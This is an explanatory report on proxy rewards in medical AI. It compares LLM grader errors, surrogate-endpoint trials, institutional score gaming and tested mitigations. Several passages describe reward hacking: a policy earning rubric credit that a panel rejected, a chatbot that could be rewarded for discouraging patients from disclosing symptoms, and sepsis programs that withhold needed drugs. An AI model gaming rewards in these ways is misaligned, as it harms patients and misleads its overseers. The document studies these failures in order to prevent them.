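With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, and measured what weighted share all three panel members rejected. These are the results for medicine:

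| Training grader | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker grader, about two thirds of the new credit was for criteria that no panel member thought the answer had met. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with this grader peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger grader reached 0.316 and was still improving.

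The graders mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied the required claim, or covered a related topic instead of the required one. A harm grader applying a rule such as "asks about suicidal thoughts and access to means" could easily give full credit to a response that asks only about suicidal thoughts.

A better grader did not solve the whole problem. In medicine, panel members who used the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving things out, so longer answers with more claims scored higher.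 A harm grade that counts only bad advice would do the opposite and reward saying as little as possible.

### Rewarding lower reported distress

Questionnaires also have a weakness that blood tests lack, because the patient decides what to report. Suppose someone's true PHQ-9 score stays at 16, but their first answers add up to only 13.

| Effect of the conversation | Reported before | Reported after | Reward for a falling score |
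|---|---|---|---|
| The person feels safe and says more | 13 | 16 | −3 |
| The person feels judged and says less | 13 | 10 | +3 |

A program rewarded for lowering symptom scores gets more reward by discouraging people from disclosing symptoms, even though their illness is unchanged. Under the rule in EmoAgent, a conversation that raised someone's score by helping them disclose symptoms would count as harmful, and the safeguard would learn to avoid whatever had helped them speak. The C-SSRS is similarly vulnerable. Its screening version asks everyone the first two questions, and the answers determine which questions follow, so an early "no" can cause the questions about intent and plans to be skipped.

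No published study seems to have observed a language model learning to make users report feeling better than they do. Current simulations may also be unable to show it. *RLVER* (2025) trains a model on a simulated user's emotion score, from 0 to 100, at the end of a conversation. This score is the nearest existing reward to "make the person feel better", though it is not a clinical scale. The simulator computes the score and passes it directly to training, so there is no separate self-report that could differ from the simulated emotion.

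The psychiatric interviewer had the opposite incentive, since its simulated patients could withhold or play down facts until it built rapport. It got better at drawing out these facts, but Schmidgall and colleagues warn that a model trained this way without constraints could learn manipulative shortcuts.

How much a chatbot could gain by discouraging disclosure depends partly on who asks the questions. If the chatbot runs the PHQ-9 itself, it can hurry past item 9 or change the subject. If a clinic sends the form a week later, the chatbot has less influence, though someone who has learned that complaining doesn't help may still hold back. Human staff can also have an incentive to discourage disclosure when an institution judges them by what patients report, as with pain scores in hospitals.

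## Trials and institutions that pursued a clinical measure

Doctors were treating patients to improve a clinical measure long before anyone trained a program to do it. In several large trials, researchers randomly assigned the treatment, which is impossible with old hospital records, and then counted the deaths. Hospitals and carmakers have also tried to improve their official scores, usually without a control group. The evidence from them is weaker on harm, but it shows how people behave once a score has consequences for them, which the trials do not.

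### Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack

Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress these beats would save lives. Its patients had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms.

Each patient first tried the study drugs, and only those for whom a drug suppressed premature beats went on to the main comparison with a placebo. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had reached that stage by March 1989. As measured by premature beats, the treatment had therefore already worked for everyone in the comparison.

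The researchers stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), attributes 43 deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group to irregular heart rhythms. Another 17 deaths in the drug group and 5 in the placebo group had other heart-related causes, mostly shock after a new heart attack. According to the report, the mechanism was unknown. Cardiologists have since tended to blame the drugs' slowing of electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged muscle.

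The drug and placebo groups had similar rates of non-fatal events, including fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and dangerous heart rhythms. A designer who rewarded fewer premature beats and penalized these events would still have missed the drugs' harm, because it appeared only in deaths.

CAST measured the effect of two drugs, not the effect of having fewer premature beats, so another way of suppressing them might be safe. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too broadly, to patients with quite different heart conditions. But a reward based on premature beats would be the same for a safe method as for a lethal one.

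### Blood pressure in septic shock

The trial closest to the work on sepsis programs tested 546C88, a drug that blocks the enzyme that makes nitric oxide. In septic shock, the body makes too much nitric oxide, which relaxes the blood vessels and causes blood pressure to collapse. In an earlier trial, the drug had kept blood pressure at the target with less norepinephrine and dopamine, but it had also reduced the heart's output and the delivery of oxygen.

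The larger trial, *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study* (2004), enrolled 797 patients in 124 intensive care units. Doctors in effect followed a policy with blood pressure as its goal, adjusting the dose to hold mean arterial pressure between 70 and 90 mmHg while they tried to withdraw other vasopressors.

After 28 days, 259 of 439 treated patients (59%) had died, compared with 174 of 358 (49%) on placebo. The independent safety board had stopped the trial early. Treated patients had more heart failure and more high blood pressure in the lungs, and a larger share of their deaths were cardiovascular. The likely explanation is that narrowing the vessels raised blood pressure but made the heart pump against more resistance, so less blood reached the organs.

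546C88 would have looked good on the original SOFA score, which does not count it or vasopressin. Replacing norepinephrine at 0.15 with 546C88 at the same blood pressure would cut the circulation score from 4 to 0. A program rewarded only for lowering SOFA scores would gain four points per patient from this switch unless the scores for other organs rose.

Adding a reward for survival helps, but how much depends on the weights. With the weights Raghu and colleagues chose, four SOFA points are worth 0.5, while a ten-point drop in the chance of survival costs about 3. The program would reject the drug if it had learned the drug's true effect on survival. In the 2022 sepsis design, the four points are worth 4 and the lost survival costs about 5, so the drug only narrowly loses. Under those weights, a drug that lowered the chance of survival by seven percentage points would still have come out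 ahead. (These sums ignore discounting, and the trial's summary doesn't report SOFA scores.)

### Glucose lowering over several years

Long-term glucose control has its own standard measure, HbA1c, the percentage of a blood protein that has glucose attached. It reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. People with diabetes who have a high HbA1c have more heart attacks and strokes, so three large trials tested whether pushing it down would prevent them. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares the results:

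| Trial | Patients | HbA1c at end, intensive and standard | Severe low glucose | Deaths with intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 6.4% and 7.5% | 16.2% and 5.1% | 22% higher |
| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 6.4% and 7.0% | 2.7% and 1.0% | 7% lower (not significant) |
| VADT | 1,791 | 6.9% and 8.4% | 21.1% and 9.9% | 6.5% higher (not significant) |

ACCORD enrolled people with long-standing type 2 diabetes, about a third of whom had already had a heart attack or similar event. The intensive group aimed for an HbA1c below 6%, and the standard group aimed for 7.0% to 7.9%. Each group had roughly 5,100 patients. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that the glucose part of the trial was planned to last 5.6 years but ended after about three and a half, with 257 deaths in the intensive group (5.0%) and 203 in the standard group (4.0%).

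The intensive groups in ACCORD and ADVANCE finished at the same HbA1c, so a reward based on the final level would score them equally. A reward based on improvement would be worse, because it would score ACCORD, the trial with the excess deaths, about twice as high. ACCORD's patients started higher, so their median HbA1c fell by 1.7 points, compared with 0.8 in ADVANCE.

Dangerously low glucose was the first suspected cause of harm. HbA1c reflects average glucose, so low readings make it look better. Someone who stays at 160 mg/dL all day averages 160, but spending two of those hours at 50 lowers the average to 151, which counts as an improvement. The glucose risk indices avoid this by penalising low readings directly.

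But low glucose may not account for the deaths. Severe hypoglycemia was even more common in VADT's intensive group than in ACCORD's, without a clear rise in mortality. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* notes that later analyses of ACCORD pointed to other predictors of death, including a starting HbA1c above 8.5% and nerve damage. A reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, adjusted for patients who switched treatment and favoured intensive therapy. That adjustment requires a model of who switched and why, while the original comparison of randomised groups does not. The excess of deaths is therefore better established than any explanation of it.

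HbA1c was a much more reliable measure of benefit in an earlier British trial, UKPDS, which enrolled people who had only just developed diabetes. As doctors had hoped, tighter control reduced damage to small blood vessels, the kind that harms the eyes and kidneys, which is a good reason to keep treating high HbA1c. According to *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications*, intensive treatment in general didn't significantly reduce deaths, but overweight patients who received the drug metformin had a 36% lower risk of death than those on conventional treatment.

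So the same measure predicted one outcome well and another poorly, and its link with death seems to have depended on the drug and on how long the patient had been ill. These trials can't be used to estimate how often such markers fail, because CAST and ACCORD are famous for their surprising results, and a marker that works as expected attracts much less attention.

### Heart pumps and the transplant queue

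In the trials, nobody gained from the measure itself, but under the US rules for allocating donor hearts, a patient's treatment decides their place in the queue.

In October 2018, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, replaced its three priority levels for adults waiting for a heart with six. Patients in shock who had an intra-aortic balloon pump, a device that inflates and deflates inside the main artery to help the heart, now qualified for status 2, the second-highest level. *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack and Messick, 2023) recounts that people consulted on the plan had warned that hospitals would insert pumps to move patients up. The committee tightened the entry criteria but kept the pump in status 2, because patients with pumps were then dying on the waiting list about as often as others at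 that level.

Colvin, Smith and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, found that the share of transplants going to patients supported only by a balloon pump or only by ECMO, which oxygenates the blood, rose from 8.8% in 2017 to 33.1% in 2019. This rise overstates the change in doctors' behaviour. The new rules sent more hearts to patients with these devices, so the share would have risen even if doctors had treated every patient as before.

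A better test looks at patients before they are ranked on the transplant waiting list. *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) compared admissions to heart intensive care units for shock caused by worsening heart failure. At seven US transplant centres, the share of these patients who received a temporary pump or similar device rose from 25.4% to 42.6%. At seven units outside the US transplant system (in Canadian hospitals and US hospitals without transplant programmes), it went from 24.5% to 24.1%. The study covered only 384 admissions, but the lack of a rise at the comparison units makes a general change in medical practice an unlikely explanation.

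In *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020) compared all patients listed from December 2018 to April 2019 with all those listed in the same months a year earlier, after working out which status the earlier patients would have had under the new rules. The share of later patients in Status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than this predicted. Listings with balloon pumps rose by 4 points, and listings that relied on low doses of heart-strengthening drugs fell by 18. Requests for an exception to the rules rose the most, by 12 points.

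The change was also widespread. Ran, Chung and colleagues (2021) found in *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy* that 91 of 96 centres put more patients in the top two levels than expected. Overall, 25.5% of patients were at those levels, compared with an expected 7.0%.

Meanwhile, the pump became a less reliable sign of danger. By 2022, patients listed in status 2 because of a balloon pump were dying on the waiting list at a rate closer to that of status 3. The 2016 evidence for putting the pump in status 2 was probably sound when the committee examined it, but it described patients who had received pumps only for medical reasons. The rule then gave doctors another reason to insert one.

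SOFA has the same weakness because its severity score also depends on treatment, but here the incentive is to treat less. A program rewarded for lowering a patient's SOFA score has a reason to withhold norepinephrine, just as a doctor seeking a heart transplant for a patient has a reason to add a pump.

It is harder to say who was harmed. *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications* describes a trial in 600 patients with shock after a heart attack. Within 30 days, 39.7% of patients with a balloon pump had died, compared with 41.3% of those without one. In a registry of nearly 17,000 patients with pumps, 1.4% had major bleeding and 0.9% lost much of the blood supply to a limb. If those figures carry over to transplant candidates, an unnecessary pump carries a small risk for the patient and little direct benefit. The greater harm is probably to whoever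 would otherwise have received the heart.

Yet the system as a whole didn't clearly get worse. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) reports that the median wait before a transplant fell from 242 days to 78, partly because more donor hearts became available. An early analysis found that six-month survival after a transplant had dropped from 93.4% to 77.9%, but other studies of the same national database found no decline. Colvin and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list barely changed between 2019 and 2024, from 8.7 to 8.4 per 100 patient-years.

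Under a tighter rule that took effect in September 2025, hospitals must usually show that heart-strengthening drugs failed before a patient with a pump can get status 2 (OPTN, *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, 2023). Carmack and Messick estimated that 65% to 83% of earlier balloon pump listings would not have met this requirement. Many of those patients may still have needed their pumps, because the old rule gave doctors no reason to try the drugs first or to record that they had.

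The rule also covers Impella, a small pump that sits inside the heart, because the committee expected hospitals to switch devices, as they were already doing. Between 2021 and 2024, the number of recipients with a balloon pump fell from 952 to 791, while the number with an Impella rose from almost none to 1,103, partly because the database added new categories. The new condition still depends on what doctors do, and it gives them a reason to start drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. After the public consultation, OPTN added an exemption for patients who have this side effect.

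### Hospital death rates and pain ratings

English hospitals have faced a score whose inputs they record themselves. The Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio (HSMR) is

HSMR = 100 × observed deaths / expected deaths,

where a formula predicts the expected deaths from details such as patients' ages and recorded illnesses. A hospital can lower its ratio by saving patients or by recording them as sicker.

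Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, examined a two-hospital trust whose ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year, which made it look much more dangerous. They plotted observed and expected deaths separately and found that observed deaths had stayed steady. Expected deaths must therefore have fallen, by about 16% if observed deaths didn't change at all.

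The same arithmetic can make a hospital look better. If 1,000 patients die and the formula predicts 1,000 deaths, the ratio is 100. If coders then list more of each patient's illnesses and the expected number of deaths rises to 1,100, the ratio falls to 91. This needn't be dishonest, since the earlier records may have been incomplete.

It is unclear how much of the national improvement came about this way. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* reports that England's overall ratio fell from 115 in 2002 to 67 in 2011, and gives several reasons to doubt that the ratio tracks quality of care. In some hospitals, for instance, patients with more recorded illnesses were *less* likely to die. But removing patients' additional illnesses from the formula changed the ratio by more than five points at only 16% of trusts. That limits how much this kind of coding could explain differences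 between most hospitals, though it is weak evidence about the national trend. These figures show that coding can move the ratio, but not that any hospital changed its coding for that purpose.

The evidence on pain ratings is less clear. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, bases part of its hospital payments on patient surveys, which used to ask how well staff had controlled pain. Critics argued that this encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids, and Medicare removed the pain questions from its payment formula from 2018. But studies have produced conflicting results on whether patients who receive more opioids give higher ratings. If they don't, hospitals had little to gain from extra prescribing, even if their doctors believed otherwise.

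### Cars strengthened on one side

In 2012, IIHS introduced its small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, strikes a barrier. Such crashes bypass the main structure at the front of most cars. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of these then earned the top rating of "good".

For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had a good rating on the driver's side. One performed at the level of a good rating, three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, identify this intrusion as the main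 reason for the lower ratings.

Two of the models, the RAV4 and a Nissan Rogue, had visible reinforcement on one side only. Two others looked symmetrical and would have passed an inspection by checklist, but the barrier intruded much farther on the passenger's side, probably because the makers had used stronger or thicker metal near the driver.

The older moderate overlap test, which uses 40% of the car's width, works as a rough control. The engineers ran it on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. Carmakers also sell many of these models in countries where the driver sits on the right, so testers there hit the right side. When tests somewhere in the world covered both sides, both sides were strong.

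This didn't require any deception. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, and every car has a driver while many have no front passenger. The study also didn't test earlier versions of the same SUVs, so passengers may have been no worse off than before 2012. It does show that a good rating on the driver's side was weak evidence about the passenger's side.

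IIHS then began testing the passenger's side as well. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none of the midsize cars in an early round had a poor or marginal structure. Because these were different kinds of car, comparing them with the SUVs can't show how much the new test had changed.

### How programs differ from people under the same incentive

The doctors in CAST and the 546C88 trial believed in the measure, did not try to exploit it, and watched their patients closely. They still gave drugs that killed some of them, because the drugs had effects that the measure didn't cover. A program that chose the same drugs would cause the same deaths, however it was trained. The trials are therefore the human evidence that applies most directly to machines.

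The institutional cases apply less well to AI, because they depend on people knowing what a rule rewards. A transplant doctor can read in the policy that a pump qualifies a patient for status 2. A program trained on hospital records has to find that connection in the data, and unless it extrapolates, it will miss any exploit that no doctor has tried. A program that can experiment in a simulator, however, can stumble on tricks that would never occur to a person.

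People also control more of the inputs than treatment programs do. Hospital staff write the diagnosis codes, and transplant doctors can request exceptions, which was their most common response to the new rules. The sepsis program of Raghu and colleagues could choose only among 25 combinations of doses. This limited control makes today's treatment programs safer than the human record suggests, but the protection would disappear if a system also wrote the notes or decided which tests to order.

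Professional norms probably restrained some doctors. All 96 transplant centres faced the same rule, yet the unexpected increase in high-priority listings ranged from 4.8% at one centre to 50.4% at another. Local competition for hearts explains part of this spread, and doctors' scruples may explain some of the rest. An AI program won't hold back in this way unless someone trains it to. But norms don't always protect the wider group of patients, because loyalty to one's own patient is among the strongest norms in medicine and gives doctors a reason to insert the pump. An AI program would not favour particular patients in this way unless its reward counted only those of the hospital that bought it.

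Transplant centres changed their listings within about six months of the new rules, but OPTN took almost seven years to put the tighter version into force. By contrast, a hospital chain could install a faulty treatment program everywhere in a day and, in principle, withdraw it just as fast once someone noticed the fault. But if the chain gave every patient the program's doses, it would have no comparison group like the placebo group available to the board that stopped the 546C88 trial.

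## Repairs that have been tested

Most repairs for a faulty reward try to limit the damage during training, before a program treats any patients. Researchers have tested them mainly in simulators and on old records.

### Staying close to ordinary practice

A proxy's correlation with the true reward can break down when a policy departs far from ordinary care, so Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty for such departures. The penalty covers the situations a policy brings about as well as the actions it chooses.

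In their glucose experiment, the ordinary policy was a program trained to imitate a standard insulin controller. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run both the ordinary policy and the new program in the simulator, and record the states they reach and the doses they give there.
2. Train a second network to guess which of the two produced a given state and dose. Its output d estimates the logarithm of a ratio, namely how often the program visits that combination divided by how often the ordinary policy does.
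3. Replace the proxy reward R̃ with R̃ − (λ/√χ²) × eᵈ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and χ² is the overall departure, also estimated from d.
4. Update the program using the new reward.

Because eᵈ equals the ratio, if the program reaches a combination 50 times as often as the ordinary policy does, the penalty is 50 times as large as for a combination that both reach equally often.

The proxy reward prioritized the monetary cost of insulin, and the true reward was a standard index of the patient's health risk. Because the clinical index was the true goal in this experiment, the results don't show whether the method can fix a program trained on a flawed index.

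| Training | True reward (thousands, median of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on doses | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a penalty on states | −54.7 |
| Proxy with a penalty on states and doses together | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The program trained on the proxy alone did about eight times worse than the policy it could have copied. With the full penalty, it achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward.

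A penalty on doses alone did not help. Giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change, but the shortfalls add up until glucose is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement. (For a chatbot rewarded on single replies, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. They can differ in longer conversations, where one reply affects what the user writes next.)

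A designer should expect somewhat worse results than those in the table, which shows each method at its best penalty strength. The researchers could identify that strength only because they knew the true reward. There is a theoretical formula for λ, but it requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which a designer can only estimate. The method also requires running the program to see which states it reaches, and that can't be done with hospital records.

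With a SOFA reward, the penalty would work best against exploits that use treatments doctors rarely choose. If doctors use a drug in 1% of decisions and the program uses it in 11%, χ² is about 1. If doctors start norepinephrine in 50% of a group of cases and the program starts it in 40%, χ² is only 0.04. The total penalty grows with the square root of χ², so it is a fifth as large in the second case. Because using norepinephrine worsens the SOFA score, a program could still withhold it somewhat more often than doctors do and lose little reward.

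The penalty partly protects against harms that the score omits, including those that appear years later, because these harms should stay near their usual level if the program's behaviour stays close to usual practice. It also discourages ending an episode early, because ordinary controllers rarely let glucose reach a fatal level. But it does not help when a measurement is less accurate for some patients than for others. If oximeters miss low oxygen in patients with darker skin, the same readings misled the doctors whose practice the program has to stay close to.

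### Inferring the reward from what doctors do

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which the doctors' recorded choices would have been best. If doctors accept a higher SOFA score to restore blood pressure, the inferred reward should give more weight to blood pressure, and nobody has to choose that weight. In principle, this corrects a scale that counts treatment as harm.

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (2023) tested one repair on records of 14,012 sepsis patients. A small decision tree identified two measurements closely linked to death: the oxygen pressure in arterial blood and the time blood takes to clot. An algorithm then inferred weights for different combinations of these and other measures.

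| Measures in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA and a shorter version, quick SOFA | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
| All of the above | 12.2% |
| Doctors' own treatment | 14.5% |

The best reward left out SOFA, but its 11.3% mortality is only an estimate, because no patient received the treatment its program recommended. The researchers first plotted mortality against expected return for patients whom doctors had treated, and mortality fell as return rose. They then estimated each program's return and used the curve to convert it into a mortality rate. Sicker patients have lower returns and die more often, so the curve would slope downwards even if the doses made no difference. A program with a higher estimated return may therefore save no additional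 lives.

The method assumes that doctors came close to maximising the inferred reward, so a program that maximised it should prescribe roughly what they did. The trained programs generally recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the doctors had given, which suggests that the inferred rewards explain the doctors' choices poorly.

Part of the explanation may be that doctors know things the records omit. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records lack blood pressure, a researcher using standard inference may conclude that B is better and that the doctors chose wrongly a quarter of the time.

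The method first fits one reward to all the recorded decisions and freezes it. It then looks for the smallest patient-specific adjustments that would make the doctors' choices look nearly optimal. In tests, the adjustments grew with the amount of information the researchers had hidden. A designer can therefore use their size to identify a set of records that is risky to learn from, but the method doesn't recover the missing facts. It also assumes the doctors are competent, so it treats a real mistake as missing information.

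*Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) trains a program to copy how clinicians manage children on ECMO, without using a reward. A program that only copies has no score to exploit, but it has little scope to improve on the clinicians. The researchers had to infer some of the clinicians' actions from their apparent effects. If a child's arterial oxygen pressure rose from 50 to 100 mmHg, they assumed a clinician had acted, although a child who improved without intervention would look the same.

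Tan and colleagues derived a reward from discharge summaries rather than from doctors' treatment decisions. A language model read each summary and graded the patient's course from 1 (sudden or early death) to 5 (survival with good recovery). On 150 summaries, it agreed with clinicians about as closely as they agreed with one another. A second network then learned a reward that ranked better-graded courses higher. In medR, by contrast, Xu and colleagues had a language model write the reward function itself.

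These grades can include harms that SOFA misses, such as leaving hospital newly dependent on dialysis. But the learned reward can still count treatment as harm. For patients with low SOFA scores, it consistently penalised higher doses of fluid and vasopressor. The penalty may be medically justified, or it may only reflect that patients who needed higher doses fared worse.

### Asking the patient

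People with diabetes often know things about their own glucose that no risk index includes. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) designed a way to use that knowledge. The user looks at a chart of past glucose and insulin and draws a line below it, high where control matched their wishes and low where it did not. A network learns to predict the line, then uses its predictions to label the remaining records.

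Training starts with a program that minimises the Magni risk. It then adjusts that program towards the user's labels, with a penalty for doses that differ from the original program's. A slider controls how strongly the preferences count.

Emerson and colleagues tested this on three virtual patients, using formulas in place of real users' drawings. Across three common goals, such as more time in the target range, the average Magni risk was 17% lower than with a standard controller tuned for the same goals. They also tested labels meant to increase insulin in the two hours before regular meals. Time in range after meals rose from 33.2% to 44.2%, but the program gave the extra insulin after the meals. Emerson and colleagues suspect that doses before meals varied too little in the training records.

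The program also performed well when the researchers reversed 80% of the labels. They reasonably regard this as good for safety, but it also suggests that the labels had limited influence, because a program that followed them faithfully would have learned roughly the opposite of the user's goal.

Patients can sometimes correct a faulty measurement too. Sleeping on a glucose sensor can make it read falsely low, which leads the controller to cut insulin. Labels meant to counter this raised the dose after such events from 0.024 to 0.032 units a minute. But the formula behind those labels favoured insulin whenever glucose changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes, so it would also favour insulin when glucose really was falling fast.

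The Magni risk shapes the original program and also scores the results, so its faults also affect the scores. The standard controller scored almost as badly with a target of 100 mg/dL as with 200. This is partly because a low target causes more dangerous lows, and partly because the Magni curve assigns a higher risk to 85 mg/dL than to 200.

Preferences do little to address delayed harm, since a glucose chart doesn't show eye damage that will appear in ten years. A patient in septic shock can't express preferences by drawing a line. Preferences could also bring back the incentive to end an episode early. The labels run from −1 to +1, so if a user marks most of the record as bad, a shorter episode can have a higher total.

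### Limits in place of weights

Like the pain limits for robots, a hard limit on treatment cannot be traded against gains elsewhere. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, show why a sepsis program may need one. They checked what a program based on an earlier design recommended when it had no limits:

| Vasopressor (micrograms/kg/min) | Doctors | Program |
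|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| Change of more than 0.75 between steps | 2.5% | 21.0% |

A fixed ceiling would prevent the highest doses but ignore differences in what patients can tolerate, so Fang and colleagues inferred the limit from doctors' records. One model generates treatment courses that differ from what doctors do, and another learns to give those courses high penalty scores, taking each patient's history into account. The program then maximises its reward while keeping the expected total penalty below a threshold. With this constraint, the excessive doses and sudden changes disappeared.

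A threshold of zero may be too low, because doctors sometimes exceeded 0.75, presumably with their sickest patients. The threshold also applies to an average, so a program could exceed it for one patient and offset that with lower values for others.

Some safeguards described as barriers are penalties that make unsafe actions less likely but still possible. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a "shield" for simulated diabetes care that penalizes insulin when glucose is below 60 mg/dL, as well as any dose whose predicted effect is unsafe. The shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the score that determines how likely the program is to choose that dose. Subtracting 5 divides the odds by about 148, so a program that would otherwise choose an unsafe dose 99.9% of the time would still choose it 87% of the time. With a penalty of 15, it would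 almost never do so.

Limits are a natural way to prevent early termination. A rule that keeps glucose within survivable levels serves the same purpose as the large penalty that Fox and colleagues added, and designers don't have to calculate how large a penalty is needed. But they can set limits only for harms they have thought of, and Laidlaw and colleagues object that limits just move the difficulty from choosing a reward to choosing the limits.

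A SOFA reward that favours too little treatment requires a minimum, such as a lowest acceptable blood pressure, because a ceiling on vasopressors does not correct it. Measurement errors can also make a limit act too late. If an oximeter reads three percentage points too high, a rule that acts at 88% will not act until the patient's true oxygen saturation has fallen to 85%. Delayed harm is hard to limit because the program would need an early measurement that reliably predicts it.

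### Checking an outcome outside the reward

Designers can also leave an outcome out of training and use it to judge the finished program, much as the CAST researchers judged their drugs by deaths.

Tan and colleagues judged their sepsis programs partly by the number of days in the first week that patients were alive and free of vasopressors, ventilators and dialysis. Patients had 0.84 fewer such days for each standard deviation by which doctors' treatment departed from the advice of the program trained on discharge summaries. The association was weaker for programs trained on survival or SOFA. But this outcome counts every day on a vasopressor as lost, so it could favour a program that withheld norepinephrine from patients who needed it. Tan and colleagues also looked at deaths and at where patients went after hospital, both of which the language model had already considered in its grades.

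Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined an outcome check with a repair to SOFA. They smoothed the steps in the score, so that platelet counts of 102 and 149 no longer count the same, and used the smoothed score to train programs that choose heparin doses for surgical patients with sepsis. The new score also gives more weight to untreated low blood pressure, although vasopressors still add points.

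When doctors' doses mostly matched those of the best program, mortality was 0.74%, compared with 1.83% overall, and the average hospital stay was 9.4 days instead of 11.1. The reward already included a penalty for death, so only length of stay was a separate check. Length of stay is a poor check by itself because an early death also shortens it. The mortality figures are also puzzling because 14.7% and 22.5% of patients in the study's two databases died within 90 days. The researchers split very long records into segments, which may explain some of the gap.

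Checking a harm scale against a well-chosen outcome can expose faults that nobody predicted, including missing harms and treatment counted as harm. Death counts do not depend on oximeter readings, so they can also reveal whether the scale is less accurate for some groups, if researchers report deaths by group. But the check covers only the follow-up period. It also weakens if designers keep choosing programs by the same outcome, because they are then partly optimising for it.

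### The errors in current practice

A common objection to keeping programs close to current practice is that they will repeat its mistakes. The theory partly supports this objection. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to actions that the ordinary policy never takes. Even when a better policy uses only actions the ordinary policy takes, the guarantee may be too weak to show that it is better.

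A penalty discourages departures without forbidding them, and the glucose program improved substantially on the controller it started from. The recommended penalty also shrinks as the proxy gets better. It is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation with the true reward, so it falls by about half when r rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Better evidence for a score can therefore justify larger departures. The program mainly loses the chance to use treatments that doctors have rarely or never tried, and those should go through a trial first anyway. If the trial succeeds and doctors adopt the treatment, designers can retrain the program against the new practice.

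This reply works less well for mistakes that nearly all doctors share. If doctors undertreat patients whose oximeters read too high, the records contain few examples of better treatment, and the penalty makes the program less likely to choose it. Those patients need accurate oxygen measurements before anyone trains a program on their records.
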